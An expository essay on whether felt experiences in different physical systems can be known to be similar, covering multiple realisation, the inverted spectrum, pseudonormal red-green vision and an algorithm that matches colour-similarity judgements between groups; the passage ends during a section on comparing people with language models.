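# Whether felt experiences in different physical systems can be known to be similar without knowing what produces them

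## What has to be shown before two experiences can be called alike

Philosophers of mind ask whether two beings with different bodies can have the same experience, and how anyone could find out. This problem combines the questions of how people know what others feel and how feeling depends on what bodies are made of. For example, a woman and a stranger might both touch a hot stove, pull back, and say that it hurts. The woman has an ordinary human nervous system, but the stranger has no nerve cells, and a quite different process links its burnt hand to its cry. Does the stranger feel what she feels?

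Philosophers use the term "phenomenal character" for what an experience is like, such as how a toothache feels. Phenomenal similarity is likeness in how two experiences feel. Many writers speak of "qualia" instead, but they use the word in different senses, which accounts for much of the apparent quarrel over whether qualia exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* uses it for the properties that sort experiences by how they feel, and hardly anyone need object to those. Frank Jackson meant features of mental states that no amount of physical information includes. Daniel Dennett meant private, ineffable features, and dismissed them as an invention of philosophers.

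A person can think about the same feeling in different ways. Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, gives the example of a cramp in his leg. If the mind is physical, he could think of the cramp feeling in a neuroscientist's terms, as a certain 40-hertz oscillation in his brain, or he could attend to it and think "this feeling". The second thought uses a phenomenal concept, which is a way of thinking of an experience by having or imagining it rather than by describing its causes or physical basis. The woman at the stove uses one when she wonders whether the stranger feels *this*. Her thought doesn't refer to nerves, so she can't learn from it what else, if anything, could have the feeling.

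The realiser of a mental state is the physical state or process that plays that state's role in a given being. Block gives the example of sleeping pills. A pill is "dormitive" if it has some property that causes sleep. Being a barbiturate is one such property, and so one realiser of dormitivity, but a pill with quite different chemistry might work just as well. Multiple realisation occurs when different kinds of realiser produce the same kind of mental state in different beings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, for which humans use the hippocampus and bees use structures called mushroom bodies.

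Memory is an easy case, because a state that stores what happened and guides later behaviour meets most of the requirements for being a memory. Pain is harder because it has both a role and a feel. Its role is that damage to the body causes it, and it causes withdrawal, complaint and the wish that it would stop. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, hold that whatever plays this role is pain. Block allows for an ersatz state that plays the whole role but lacks the feeling. So finding that something in the stranger plays the role of pain does not, without further argument, establish how the stranger feels.

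The same worry applies to a functional duplicate, a being whose inner states have the same causes and effects as ours, whatever it is made of. A claim that a being is a functional duplicate has to specify how detailed the match is. People know from common sense that pain makes people moan, but it took experiments to discover that the stronger a stimulus already is, the more it must change before anyone notices. A being could match humans in every way known from common sense without matching them in any of the ways discovered by experiment.

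### Why the theory of mind depends on the answer

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that sensations are brain processes, much as water is H2O. Hilary Putnam replied in 1967 that pain seems to occur in animals as unlike us as the octopus, and that no single brain state is likely to be common to them all. He argued that if one mental kind is realised by several distinct physical states, it cannot be identical with any one of them. Some mental kinds are realised in this way, so those kinds are not brain states. The reasoning is valid, so the argument's success depends mainly on whether all these animals share a single mental kind.

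Defenders of multiple realisation cannot show that two states are alike by pointing to a shared realiser, because a case with a shared realiser is not a case of multiple realisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Mark Couch argued in 2004 that a defender of multiple realisation must show both that the physical states differ in kind and that the functional properties are the same in kind. Philosophers had concentrated on the physical differences and mostly taken the sameness for granted. Nick Zangwill had already complained in 1992 that multiple realisation across species had "never been proven". He pointed out that animals with different senses and limbs have different patterns of cause and effect except at the coarsest level of description.

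Inferring different experiences from different realisers begs the question just as badly as inferring the same pain from the same anatomy, since both assume a link between realiser and feeling. In a 2004 passage quoted in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Thomas Polger expects the experiences of octopuses or aliens to differ from ours to the extent that their brains do. He may be right, but someone who relies on that expectation to deny that the stranger is in pain has already assumed the link.

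In *The Multiple Realization Book*, Polger and Shapiro try to make "the same but different" precise. They count two things as multiple realisers of a kind if one scientific classification groups them together and another separates them, the features that separate them are among those that group them together, and the difference goes beyond ordinary variation within the kind. Two corkscrews of different colours do not qualify, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Two corkscrews with slightly different handles do not qualify either, because although handle length matters to the job, small differences in it are ordinary variation. The scheme works for corkscrews because everyone knows what a corkscrew is for. Applying it to the stove example requires a classification of feelings that already covers both the woman and the stranger, and whether anyone can construct one is disputed.

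In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that defenders of multiple realisation classify minds by a coarser standard than brains. These defenders apply the single word "pain" to a great many creatures, but count every small difference between nervous systems as a difference of kind. Answering the objection requires saying how alike two states must be to count as the same.

### What "they feel the same" may mean

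The weakest claim is that both systems feel something. It would be false if one of them withdrew its hand and complained but felt nothing. If it is true, we still know little about whether their experiences are alike, since a burn and the taste of mint are both felt.

A more informative claim is that both feel the same *kind* of thing, for example that the stranger is in pain rather than having an experience more like hearing a loud noise. Kinds can be broad or narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with patches of vermilion, crimson and turquoise. Seeing the crimson patch has something in common with seeing blood or a ripe tomato that seeing the turquoise patch lacks, but it also has a quality of its own that seeing the vermilion patch lacks.

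Two people may therefore have the same kind of experience and still differ in its exact quality. The woman's burn might sting while the stranger's throbs. Such differences probably occur all the time among humans. In 1968 Hurvich and colleagues measured which wavelength each of 50 people saw as green with no trace of yellow or blue. The wavelengths ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, and a shift of 15 nanometres is enough to make such a light look distinctly bluish or yellowish. If experiences can be compared between people at all, some of these subjects had slightly different experiences of the same light.

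A being's own experiences also resemble one another to different degrees. For the woman, a burn feels more like a scald than like an itch, and more like an itch than like the smell of coffee. The full table of such judgements, for every pair in a set of experiences, is the similarity structure of that set. The stranger might produce the same table, but its experiences might still have different qualities, just as a street plan differs from its mirror image even though the distance between every pair of corners is the same.

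Intensity and unpleasantness have to be compared separately from quality and from each other. People who enjoy chillies seek out a strong burn, while even faint nausea can be very unpleasant. Both are hard to compare between two beings, even when each gives a rating. Suppose the woman and the stranger both rate the burn at seven out of ten. Each has probably set the top of the scale at the worst pain it has known or can imagine, so the matching ratings show only that the burn falls at about the same place in each one's range. If the stranger's range is narrow, its seven may be mild by her standards.

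None of these likenesses guarantees all the others. The stranger might feel something as bad as her pain but unlike anything she has felt. Someone deciding how quickly to pull the stranger off the stove would care much more about how bad the feeling is than about its exact quality. Putnam's argument requires sameness of kind, and Couch objected that mere similarity is not enough for that argument. A claim that two experiences are alike is incomplete unless it specifies in what respect they are alike and whether a rough match is enough.

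### What would count as a test

A test is an observation whose outcome one should expect to differ according to whether the two experiences are alike. Probability makes the definition sharper. Let E be the outcome, and compare how likely E is if the experiences are alike (in some stated respect) with how likely it is if they are unlike:

odds of "alike" after E = odds before E × P(E | alike) / P(E | unlike)

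If the stranger would say "it hurts" 95 times in 100 on either hypothesis, the fraction is 1 and its saying so should change nobody's mind. If it would choose an ice pack over a sweet 80 times in 100 if the burn felt to it as it does to her, and 40 times in 100 if not, then choosing the ice pack would double the odds that the burn feels the same to both. These figures are invented, and real ones would depend on assumptions about how feelings relate to choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Shapiro made a similar point in 2008 about claims of multiple realisation. He argued that such claims can be tested only with auxiliary assumptions, and that it matters a great deal whether these require exact likeness or only similarity.

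Mechanism-independent evidence consists of reports, discriminations, choices and similarity judgements, used without assuming which physical mechanism produces experience. It includes the stranger's complaint, its ability to tell a burn from a scald, what it will give up to avoid another burn, and its judgement that burns are more like scalds than like itches. A brain scan does not count if its value depends on assuming that activity in a certain region produces pain. That assumption may be sound for the woman. The stranger has no such region, so the assumption either does not apply or implies that the stranger feels no pain, and nobody has checked whether beings like it need that region to feel pain.

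The classic reason to doubt all such evidence is the inverted spectrum, a hypothetical case in which two people name and sort colours alike while their colour experiences are systematically exchanged. John Locke described it in 1689. He suggested that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's; each would still call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, and neither could find out. For people with ordinary colour vision, a simple exchange of opposite hues would have detectable effects, because human colour experience is asymmetrical. Yellows are most vivid when they are light, blues when they are darker, and people can tell apart more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. Someone with exchanged hues would therefore make some odd judgements about lightness and miss some differences that others see. Sydney Shoemaker answered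 that the thought experiment does not need full human colour vision, since a creature that sees only blacks, whites and greys could have its shades reversed. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon have argued in response that every possible space of such qualities must be asymmetrical somewhere.

The thought experiment supports a short sceptical argument. First, what other people do and say is no more likely if tomatoes look the same to them as to the woman than if their colours are exchanged. Second, she has no other evidence. She therefore does not know how tomatoes look to anyone else. Some philosophers reject the first step because they hold that an experience's reddish quality just is its representing something as red. If so, she can find out how tomatoes look to other people by asking them. Others reject the second step because other people are biologically like her, which is evidence that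 they feel as she does. That reply may well be good enough for her neighbours, but it does not help with the stranger because it depends on biological similarity.

### Three possible answers

One possible answer is that there is a fact about whether two experiences feel alike, and that evidence which doesn't depend on knowing what produces them can test it. Functionalists can reach this view directly, because they hold that a sufficiently thorough study of what a state does is also a study of how it feels. Others may argue for it on the grounds that differences in feeling affect what beings can distinguish, what they choose and which things they find alike. Two beings that matched in all these ways but differed in feeling would be a counterexample, so people who hold this view have to explain why no such pair exists or why one is too unlikely to worry about.

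Similarity may instead be a fact that nobody can test without a theory of the mechanism. This answer fits well with phenomenal realism, the view that experience is real and not definable in terms of function, so that facts about who has it may go beyond our evidence. Phenomenal realists need not accept the answer, though, since their view says only that the facts *may* go beyond the evidence. Integrated information theory holds that experience depends on how the parts of a system act on one another. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), two systems can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and even pass through the same overall sequence of internal states, yet differ in the causal structure that the theory ties to experience. If the theory is true, comparing behaviour alone will not reveal the difference, and critics have asked how anyone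 could test such a theory. There is also no agreed theory to apply. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which deals with consciousness in AI systems, finds that scientific theories still disagree about which mechanisms matter and at what level of organisation. It treats the disagreement as one that evidence can settle, but only by assuming that a system's organisation fixes its experience and that the experience can be discovered from that organisation. Block's harder problem, which concerns an android that behaves as we do, arises because any such theory has to start from creatures like us.

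The remaining answer, the classification view, is that once all the physical and functional likenesses between two states are known, whether they count as the same experience is a matter of how a word is applied. Jade is a rough analogy. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and someone who knew everything about both would not be missing a deeper fact about whether they are really one stone. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau traces the difficulty to vagueness in our concepts of conscious states and denies that there are hidden facts science cannot discover. The view applies only beyond a certain point, so it is compatible with the woman and her sister plainly feeling the same kind of thing when they burn their hands. It is therefore milder than what Shoemaker called the Frege-Schlick view, on which comparing how experiences feel makes sense only within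 one person's life.

A person could also give different answers for different ways in which two experiences might be alike. They might hold that we can learn from the stranger's choices how unpleasant its burn is, that we would need a theory of the mechanism to know whether it feels anything at all, and that there is no fact about whether its burn stings in quite the way hers does.

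## People whose red and green eye pigments may be exchanged

Locke imagined two men whose colour experiences were exchanged. Research on inherited colour blindness suggests that some real people may differ in much the same way, seeing green where others see red and vice versa. Vision scientists call this supposed condition pseudonormal vision, because people who had it would seem to see colours normally. In *Pseudonormal Vision*, Nida-Rümelin (1996) used it to argue that several popular theories of mind conflict with colour science. She had earlier discussed an exchange of eye pigments as an imaginary case, and learned three years later that scientists had already proposed it as a real one.

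### From pigments to hues

The human retina has three types of cone, the cells that colour vision depends on. Each type normally contains its own photopigment, a substance that absorbs some wavelengths of light better than others. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* (Benson, Manning and Brainard, 2014) uses typical peaks of about 559 nanometres for the long-wavelength (L) cones, 530 for the middle-wavelength (M) cones and 421 for the short-wavelength (S) cones.

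A single cone cannot signal colour, since a dim light near its peak and a brighter light further away may excite it equally. The visual system therefore has to compare cones of different types. According to opponent-process theory, two channels carry the results to the brain. Nida-Rümelin takes a simple version of the theory from a textbook by the vision scientist Robert Boynton. If l, m and s are the average stimulation of the L, M and S cones in a small area of the retina, then:

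red–green signal = l − m

yellow–blue signal = l + m − s

An object looks reddish when the red–green signal is positive, greenish when it is negative, and neither when it is zero. The further the signal is from zero, the redder or greener the object looks. Positive values of the other signal go with yellow and negative values with blue.

This theory explains red–green blindness simply. The L and M cones of a red–green-blind person contain the same pigment, so any light excites both types equally and l − m is always zero. Some have the M pigment in both types, and others have the L pigment in both. On the model of inheritance that Nida-Rümelin describes, one gene causes the L cones to produce the M pigment, and a different gene causes the M cones to produce the L pigment. A man who inherited both genes would not be colour-blind, because his L and M cones would still contain different pigments,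 each type having the other's. Nida-Rümelin reports a 1974 estimate by T. P. Piantanida, predicted from genetics rather than counted from known cases, that this happens in around 14 of every 10,000 males.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that light from a ripe tomato stimulates a normal person's L cones to a level of 0.7 and the M cones to 0.3. The red–green signal is then +0.4. In a pseudonormal person, the same light stimulates the L cones to 0.3 and the M cones to 0.7, so the signal is −0.4, which in a normal person would go with seeing something green. The yellow–blue signal stays the same because it depends on the sum of the two levels, which is 1.0 in both cases.

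### What other people could notice

A pseudonormal child would learn the word "red" from tomatoes and fire engines, as other children do. He could tell apart the same colours as they can, because reversing the sign of every red–green signal keeps different signals different. He would also agree that orange is more like red than green, since the exchange would alter his experiences of all three colours together. Boynton expected such a person to have normal colour vision except for the reversal of red and green, and thought the reversal would be "difficult, if not impossible, to prove".

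All the everyday evidence that doesn't depend on the mechanism therefore suggests that this person sees tomatoes as others do. But this evidence can't rule out that his reds and greens are reversed, since he would name, sort and compare colours in much the same way if they were. The only reason to suspect a difference is the belief, which is about the mechanism, that a negative red–green signal goes with an experience of green in everyone. Unlike the stranger at the stove, the pseudonormal man is hard to judge because he is physically so like us. If his brain works as ours do, and receives from tomatoes the signal that ours receive from grass, then tomatoes presumably look to him as grass looks to us.

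Careful laboratory experiments might still reveal the exchange if red and green have innately different effects, for instance on emotion, and if learning does not override the difference. Nida-Rümelin leaves this open, and her argument depends on it being an empirical question.

### Theories that rule the case out in advance

She starts from the premise that no philosophical theory should class a hypothesis as incoherent, unstatable or false if colour scientists accept or seriously consider it. Her argument does not depend on whether pseudonormal people exist. She allows that philosophers may sometimes have good enough reasons to override the premise, but says they should then be able to offer a different theory that is in some relevant sense empirically equivalent.

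Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein hold that tomatoes look red to someone if the ordinary rules of language make it appropriate to say so. These rules don't require anyone to examine retinas. Pseudonormal people would satisfy them, so these philosophers have to deny that pseudonormal people's reds and greens are reversed. Conceptual functionalists, who take functionalism to give the meaning of "seeing red", face a similar difficulty. If red and green turned out to have no innate differences in their effects, pseudonormal people would pass every psychological test while seeing the colours the other way round. A conceptual functionalist has to call that outcome incoherent, although only experiments can show whether the effects differ.

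David Lewis, a functionalist, proposed that how something looks to a person depends on which population we compare the person with. On his account, grass looks red to a pseudonormal man compared with most people, because it puts him in the brain state that plays the role of seeing red in them. Compared with other pseudonormal people, he sees it as green. Nida-Rümelin objects that colour scientists make a stronger claim when they assume that one type of physiological state is responsible for sensations of red in all human beings. This is supposed to be a substantive discovery, but on Lewis's definition it would follow merely from the fact that some state plays the role of seeing red in normal people.

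She also considers a functionalist who redefines the cones by their sensitivity to light. Any cone that contains the L pigment would then count as an L cone, and tomatoes would look red to pseudonormal people after all. The functionalist could add that we choose between the definitions for convenience, and that how tomatoes look to these people is therefore a matter of convention. This is close to the classification view.

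Nida-Rümelin replies by imagining a man whose pigments change places in adulthood. Colour science predicts that he would report a drastic change in how things look, but on the new definition nothing would have changed. She adds that the new definition would let the same brain state go with red in one person and green in another. The two people would differ only in which light had caused the state, and the brain receives no information about that.

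Her example is convincing for the man whose pigments change in adulthood. He can compare how tomatoes look now with how he remembers them, so his report is evidence that his experiences have changed, even if we don't know what produces them. The example is less convincing for someone born with exchanged pigments, because he has no earlier experiences to compare and his brain may have adjusted to its unusual cones in infancy.

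### Ross's objection

Ross (1999), in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, accepts that two pigments could be exchanged but denies that this alone would reverse anyone's experience of red and green. He argues that Nida-Rümelin's inference from pigments to experiences requires phenomenal internalism, the view that a person's internal physical state determines the phenomenal character of his experience. Phenomenal externalists hold instead that the character of a colour experience also depends on the physical properties of the object seen. An externalist can say that both men see the tomato's redness, but that one man's visual system encodes it with a positive signal and the other's with a negative one. Nida-Rümelin had called it mysterious that one brain state should go with two different colours. Ross replies that this is mysterious only to someone who already assumes internalism.

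Nida-Rümelin responded in the same year, and Ross describes her response in a second note under the same main title. She allowed that philosophical criticism could disprove scientists' assumptions, but said that externalists would then have to offer an alternative empirical theory that explains the data on colour vision. She also argued that vision scientists implicitly accept that colour experiences have real, intrinsic phenomenal qualities. Ross answered that externalists can use opponent-process theory as it stands. They would need another theory only if the data already included cases of reversed experience, and the dispute is about whether such cases exist. He also objected to the word "intrinsic" because it presupposes that the qualities are inside the perceiver.

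Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, a later handbook chapter, rejects her further claim that the success of colour science supports internalism. He argues that scientists' statements about how colours feel rest on a controversial trust in introspection. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer agrees with Ross that the argument for reversed experience needs internalism, but he accepts internalism and, in *On qualia, relations, and structure in color experience* (1999), argues against the externalist approach.

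Ross is right that the argument needs this extra premise, and examining someone's pigments could not establish it. But externalists also have to explain why, if the colour of the tomato helps to fix how it looks, the man whose pigments changed in adulthood would say that it had turned green. They could answer that his negative signals had represented green things for decades and would not immediately start representing red things. How a tomato looks would then depend partly on the signal's history, which is different in a person born with exchanged pigments.

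### Whether hue follows the cell or the signal

Both philosophers assume that exchanged pigments would reverse the red–green signal. This happens only if the nerve connections behind the cones stay as they would have been with normal pigments. Nida-Rümelin treats an L cone filled with M pigment as still an L cone, with its usual connection to the positive side of the channel, and she says the three cone types can be distinguished by their form.

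*A simpler primate brain*, a 2014 review of vision in marmosets, reports that S cones are smaller and rarer than other cones and resemble rods in some molecular respects. But Benson and colleagues write that the only known difference between L and M cones is the opsin, the protein part of the pigment. *Cone Opsins and Inherited Retinal Disease*, a 2026 review, defines all three cone types by the opsin they produce, which is much the same redefinition that Nida-Rümelin rejected. In humans, the genes for the L and M opsins lie in sequence on the X chromosome, and a control region determines which one a given cone uses. If nothing else distinguishes the two types, a cone that produces the L pigment is just an L cone, and it's unclear what it would mean to call it an M cone with the wrong pigment.

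If L and M cones carry no other chemical marker, growing nerve cells cannot use such a marker to connect the two types to opposite sides of a channel. Benson and colleagues conclude that the visual system probably has to learn the difference from the cones' responses to light. They used a simulation to test whether those responses contain enough information.

They simulated a patch of 400 cones and exposed it to two million samples from natural images that record the full spectrum of light at each point. They then calculated the correlation between the responses of every pair of cones. Nearby cones tended to respond alike, and at a given distance two cones with the same pigment responded more alike than two with different pigments. They used a statistical method called multidimensional scaling to turn these correlations into a map that placed cones closer together when their responses were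 more strongly correlated. On the map, the L and M cones formed separate groups. In a patch with typical pigments and equal numbers of L and M cones, the procedure classified all of them correctly. It did worse when one type greatly outnumbered the other or when the two pigments' sensitivity peaked at nearly the same wavelength.

Once the cones are separated into two groups, the S cones show which group is L and which is M, because the S pigment is closer in sensitivity to the M pigment than to the L pigment. When the researchers left out the S cones, the labels became arbitrary.

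If a developing visual system sorts its cones in some such way, a pseudonormal infant's cones would end up with connections that suit the pigments they contain. Light from a tomato would produce a signal of +0.4, as it does in everyone else. Nida-Rümelin and Ross would have no reversed signal to disagree about, and even an internalist would have no reason to think the tomato looked green.

The simulation does not show that real visual systems work like this. According to Benson and colleagues, some researchers think that the retina connects L and M cones without regard to type and that the cortex separates their signals, while others have found varying degrees of selective connection in the retina. Some evidence suggests that experience matters. Red–green vision develops over a baby's first three months, and monkeys raised entirely under single-wavelength lights were later worse at telling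 colours apart. Such lighting did not affect the simulated procedure, however, so the procedure is at best an incomplete model of what happens in monkeys. The adjustment might also come after the red–green channel. The signal would then still be reversed, later stages of processing would learn to treat negative values as other people's treat positive ones, and the dispute between internalists and externalists would remain.

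There is also evidence against the simple formula. If l − m is always zero in red–green-blind people, nothing should look reddish or greenish to them. Wachtler, Dohrmann and Hertel (2004) asked people with only one opsin gene on the X chromosome to rate how much of each hue they saw in a light. They used "red" and "green" consistently, and their use of the words depended partly on the light's intensity. They may not mean by "red" quite what other people mean, so the result doesn't prove that they have ordinary experiences of red. But the researchers say that earlier models of colour vision cannot account for it. We should therefore be cautious about inferring the hue of a pseudonormal person's experience directly from the value of l − m.

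### Adding a pigment to adult eyes

In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009) tested what happens when an adult eye acquires a new pigment. According to *Color blindness corrected by gene therapy* (Dolgin, 2009), the team introduced the gene for the missing L pigment into the eyes of two adult monkeys that had been unable to tell red from green since birth. As some of their cones began to produce the pigment, the monkeys became able to distinguish colours as animals with three cone types typically do.

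The experiment shows that an adult visual system can make some use of signals from a new pigment, but not how colours look to the monkeys. Their brains may have learned to treat the altered cones as a new type, and red things may have taken on a new appearance. Or their brains may have kept treating those cones as before, and the new pigment created differences in response that the monkeys could use. Either would explain why the monkeys became better at telling colours apart.

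*Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision*, a 2020 critique, argues that the altered cones may still be functioning as green cones, with greater sensitivity to long wavelengths. Cornelissen and Brenner had proposed training a monkey to tell a red disc from a green one, and their simulations suggested that replacing the pigment in some cones would not by itself let it do so. According to the critique, even success at that task might not be conclusive, because only part of the retina had received the pigment and a monkey could compare how a disc looked through the treated and untreated areas. *Plasticity in perception*, a review from the same year, concludes that it is uncertain how far the monkeys' brains used existing pathways and how far they recalibrated them, and that nobody knows how the added pigment affects the experience of colour.

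Evidence from people is also indirect. The review describes a study in which people with unusual colour vision wore filters that strengthened reddish–greenish contrasts. After a few days they reported stronger contrasts even with the filters off. This suggests that the adult visual system can change how strongly it responds to these contrasts, but it does not show that a hue can change from red to green. In *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, researchers treated four children aged 10 to 15 whose cones had not worked since birth. Afterwards, two showed strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual cortex. Those signals show that dormant pathways can start working late in childhood, but they do not show which hues go with the signals.

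A better test would be to exchange the pigments of an adult with normal vision and ask over several years how tomatoes looked. If the subject said at first that they looked green, and later that they looked red again, that would suggest that hue can come to follow the signal. But the answers would still depend on memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who again uses colour words spontaneously, as before an exchange, but seems to remember that things once looked very different. Such a person might reasonably wonder whether the memory was wrong.

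### Whether anyone has the condition

In his handbook chapter, Ross cites Palmer's 1999 statement that nobody has detected pseudonormal vision, but Palmer thought that a small number of people with apparently normal colour vision probably had reversed reds and greens. Piantanida estimated how many there might be, but the estimate assumes that something other than pigment makes a cone an L or M cone, and later research has not found what that could be.

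Such a person would also be hard to identify. Nida-Rümelin suggests that if behaviour gave no sign of the exchange, one would have to examine the retina. But if L and M cones differ only in pigment, the examiner would find some cones with each pigment, as in any normal eye. To show that the pigments had been exchanged, the examiner would have to trace the cones' connections and find that their inputs to the red–green channel were reversed. Even then, an externalist could accept the finding but deny that tomatoes looked green to that person.

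## Matching colour judgements between people, and between people and language models

Nobody could tell from everyday talk that a person had pseudonormal vision. But people can also judge how similar two colours are, and nobody teaches children whether a particular mauve is closer to a particular teal or beige. With enough of these judgements, a researcher can compare the pattern of similarities among one person's colours with the pattern among another's, without relying on colour names.

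*Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for matching colour judgements between groups. Subjects rate how similar pairs of colours look. Each group's ratings give a similarity structure, and an algorithm matches the two structures without any information about which colour is which. Most earlier comparisons worked label by label, checking, for instance, whether two people gave the same pair of red and blue swatches similar ratings. This assumes that the red swatch produces corresponding experiences in both people, which the inverted spectrum calls into question.

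### How the algorithm finds a match

Someone with two maps of the same town, neither of which had any street names, could work out which corner was which from the distances between corners. The algorithm treats colours in the same way. If colour i in the first structure goes with colour k in the second, and j goes with l, then i and j should differ about as much as k and l do. The cost of a match measures how far it falls short of this:

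cost = Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl

The sum runs over every choice of i, j, k and l. D_ij is how different the first person finds colours i and j, and D′_kl is how different the second person finds colours k and l. Γ_ik is the weight that the match assigns from colour i to colour k. With n colours, each gives or receives a total weight of 1/n, so all the weights add up to 1. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two structures is the smallest value of the sum over all such sets of weights.

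Suppose that one person sees three colours, A, B and C, and rates the differences between them as AB = 1, BC = 2 and AC = 3. Another person sees three colours, X, Y and Z, and rates the differences as XY = 3, YZ = 1 and XZ = 2. If we match A with Y, B with Z, and C with X, then AB corresponds to YZ (both 1), BC to XZ (both 2) and AC to XY (both 3), so the total mismatch between the two sets of ratings is 0.

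The second match pairs A with X, B with Y, and C with Z. The squared differences are (1 − 3)² = 4 for AB and XY, (2 − 1)² = 1 for BC and YZ, and (3 − 2)² = 1 for AC and XZ, which add up to 6. The formula counts every pair twice, once as AB and once as BA, and multiplies each term by two weights of 1/3, so the weighted total is 12/9, or 4/3. The other four one-to-one matches give totals between 4/9 and 16/9, so the first match has the lowest total.

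Researchers look at the labels only at this point. If A and Y are the same red swatch, that swatch has the same place in both people's structures. If A and X are the same red swatch, the result is odd, because the second person's experience of a different swatch has the place that red has for the first person.

One can try all six ways of matching three colours one-to-one, but 93 colours have far too many possible matches to try, a number 145 digits long. The algorithm therefore starts from random weights and improves them step by step. It can get stuck on a mediocre match, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 200 times for each comparison and kept the best result.

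### Colours that could change places unnoticed

Suppose instead that both people give the ratings AB = 2, BC = 2 and AC = 3. Matching every colour with itself gives a mismatch of 0, but so does exchanging A and C while leaving B alone, because B is equally far from both. (Exchanging A and B would give a mismatch of 4/9.) If the second person had the A experience wherever the first had the C experience, and vice versa, the two would fill in identical tables, and the algorithm could not distinguish the two matches.

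A symmetry of the structure is a relabelling that leaves every distance unchanged. In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, Xu and Kanan (2026) briefly prove that applying a symmetry never changes how well a match fits, so neither more ratings nor a better algorithm can reveal that colours have been exchanged by a symmetry. The mathematics was already known, but they point out that an experimenter can check for this problem before collecting any data.

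Philosophers and vision scientists had long argued about whether the space of human colours has any symmetries. In the example, this is the question of whether the human table is more like the first table, where nothing can be swapped, or the second, where A and C can.

In 1999, Stephen Palmer concluded that behaviour would reveal a person who saw the colours of the rainbow in reverse order, but that three other rearrangements might go undetected. The first exchanges red with green. The second exchanges yellow with blue and black with white, so that hue and lightness still match. The third does both. Whether any of these really preserves all the relations between colours depends on how important categories such as pink and brown are. English speakers treat light red as a separate colour, pink, but have no equally basic word for light green. If this is because pink really looks more distinct,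 a person with red and green exchanged would notice a distinct extra colour among the pale greens and wonder why everyone else saw one among the pale reds. Palmer also stated a general limit, which he called the isomorphism constraint. Behaviour can show how a person's experiences are related to one another, but it cannot show a difference between two people that leaves all those relations unchanged.

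C. L. Hardin, a philosopher who brought colour science into the debate, thought human colour space was too asymmetrical for a swap of colour experiences to go unnoticed. Reds and yellows seem warm, while greens and blues seem cool. Someone whose experiences of red and green were swapped would find red cool and yellow warm, though other people find both warm. Sundström (2002) sets out the reasoning behind arguments like Hardin's in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*. An unnoticed inversion requires two people's experiences to differ in their qualities but share the same structure, so it is impossible if every swap of qualities changes that structure.

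*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published Palmer's article, also printed several replies. One of them, *Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999), objects that Palmer's constraints leave many other rearrangements open and depend on accidents of the human visual system. The second point matters because functionalists make a claim about all possible minds, which would include Shoemaker's creature that sees only blacks, whites and greys. Ross, in *An externalist approach to understanding color experience* (1999), objects that even if there are symmetries, Palmer's argument assumes phenomenal internalism, as Nida-Rümelin's did.

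*The scrambling theorem* (2006) goes further and offers a proof that any one-to-one scrambling of colour experiences is logically possible, whether or not colour space is symmetrical. In the first three-colour table, for example, a person's experiences of A and B could be exchanged while the process by which he turns experiences into ratings also differs, in a way that exactly compensates. He would still answer AB = 1, BC = 2 and AC = 3. Hardin's argument therefore also has to assume that everybody gives equally close ratings to experiences that feel equally alike. That is reasonable to assume about human beings, and a proof of logical possibility gives no grounds for thinking that anyone's colours are in fact scrambled. But no table of judgements can confirm the assumption, because it concerns how experiences produce judgements.

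### Matching groups of people

Kawakita and colleagues recruited their subjects online. After excluding people who answered carelessly or whose colour vision didn't seem to match their description of it, they had 426 subjects with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind subjects, most of them probably red–green-blind. In each trial, two coloured discs appeared on the subject's own screen for a quarter of a second, and the subject rated on an eight-step scale how different they looked.

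The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated them all. Typical subjects rated 162 pairs each, and colour-blind subjects rated 81. The researchers therefore pooled ratings from groups of 128 randomly chosen people, using 75 ratings from each person. They arranged the 93 colours as points in a space so that the distances between them fitted the pooled ratings as well as possible. These distances are D and D′ in the formula. The researchers made 20 comparisons of each kind, with new random groups each time. The table shows the average share of colours for which the algorithm ranked the same swatch first, in the top three or in the top five.

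| Groups compared | First place | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Some of the 93 colours are nearly identical, and the algorithm easily confuses them, which helps explain why the first-place rate was only 51 per cent for two groups of people with normal eyesight. When Xu and Kanan reanalysed the 93-colour data, at least one pair of near-identical colours always changed places, although colours on average ended up close to where they belonged.

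The result for typical groups supports Hardin more than Palmer. If exchanging reds and greens left the ratings nearly unchanged, the algorithm should often have returned the reversed match, and the top-five rate would have been very low each time it did. The rate averaged 94 per cent over 20 comparisons, so there can have been hardly any reversals.

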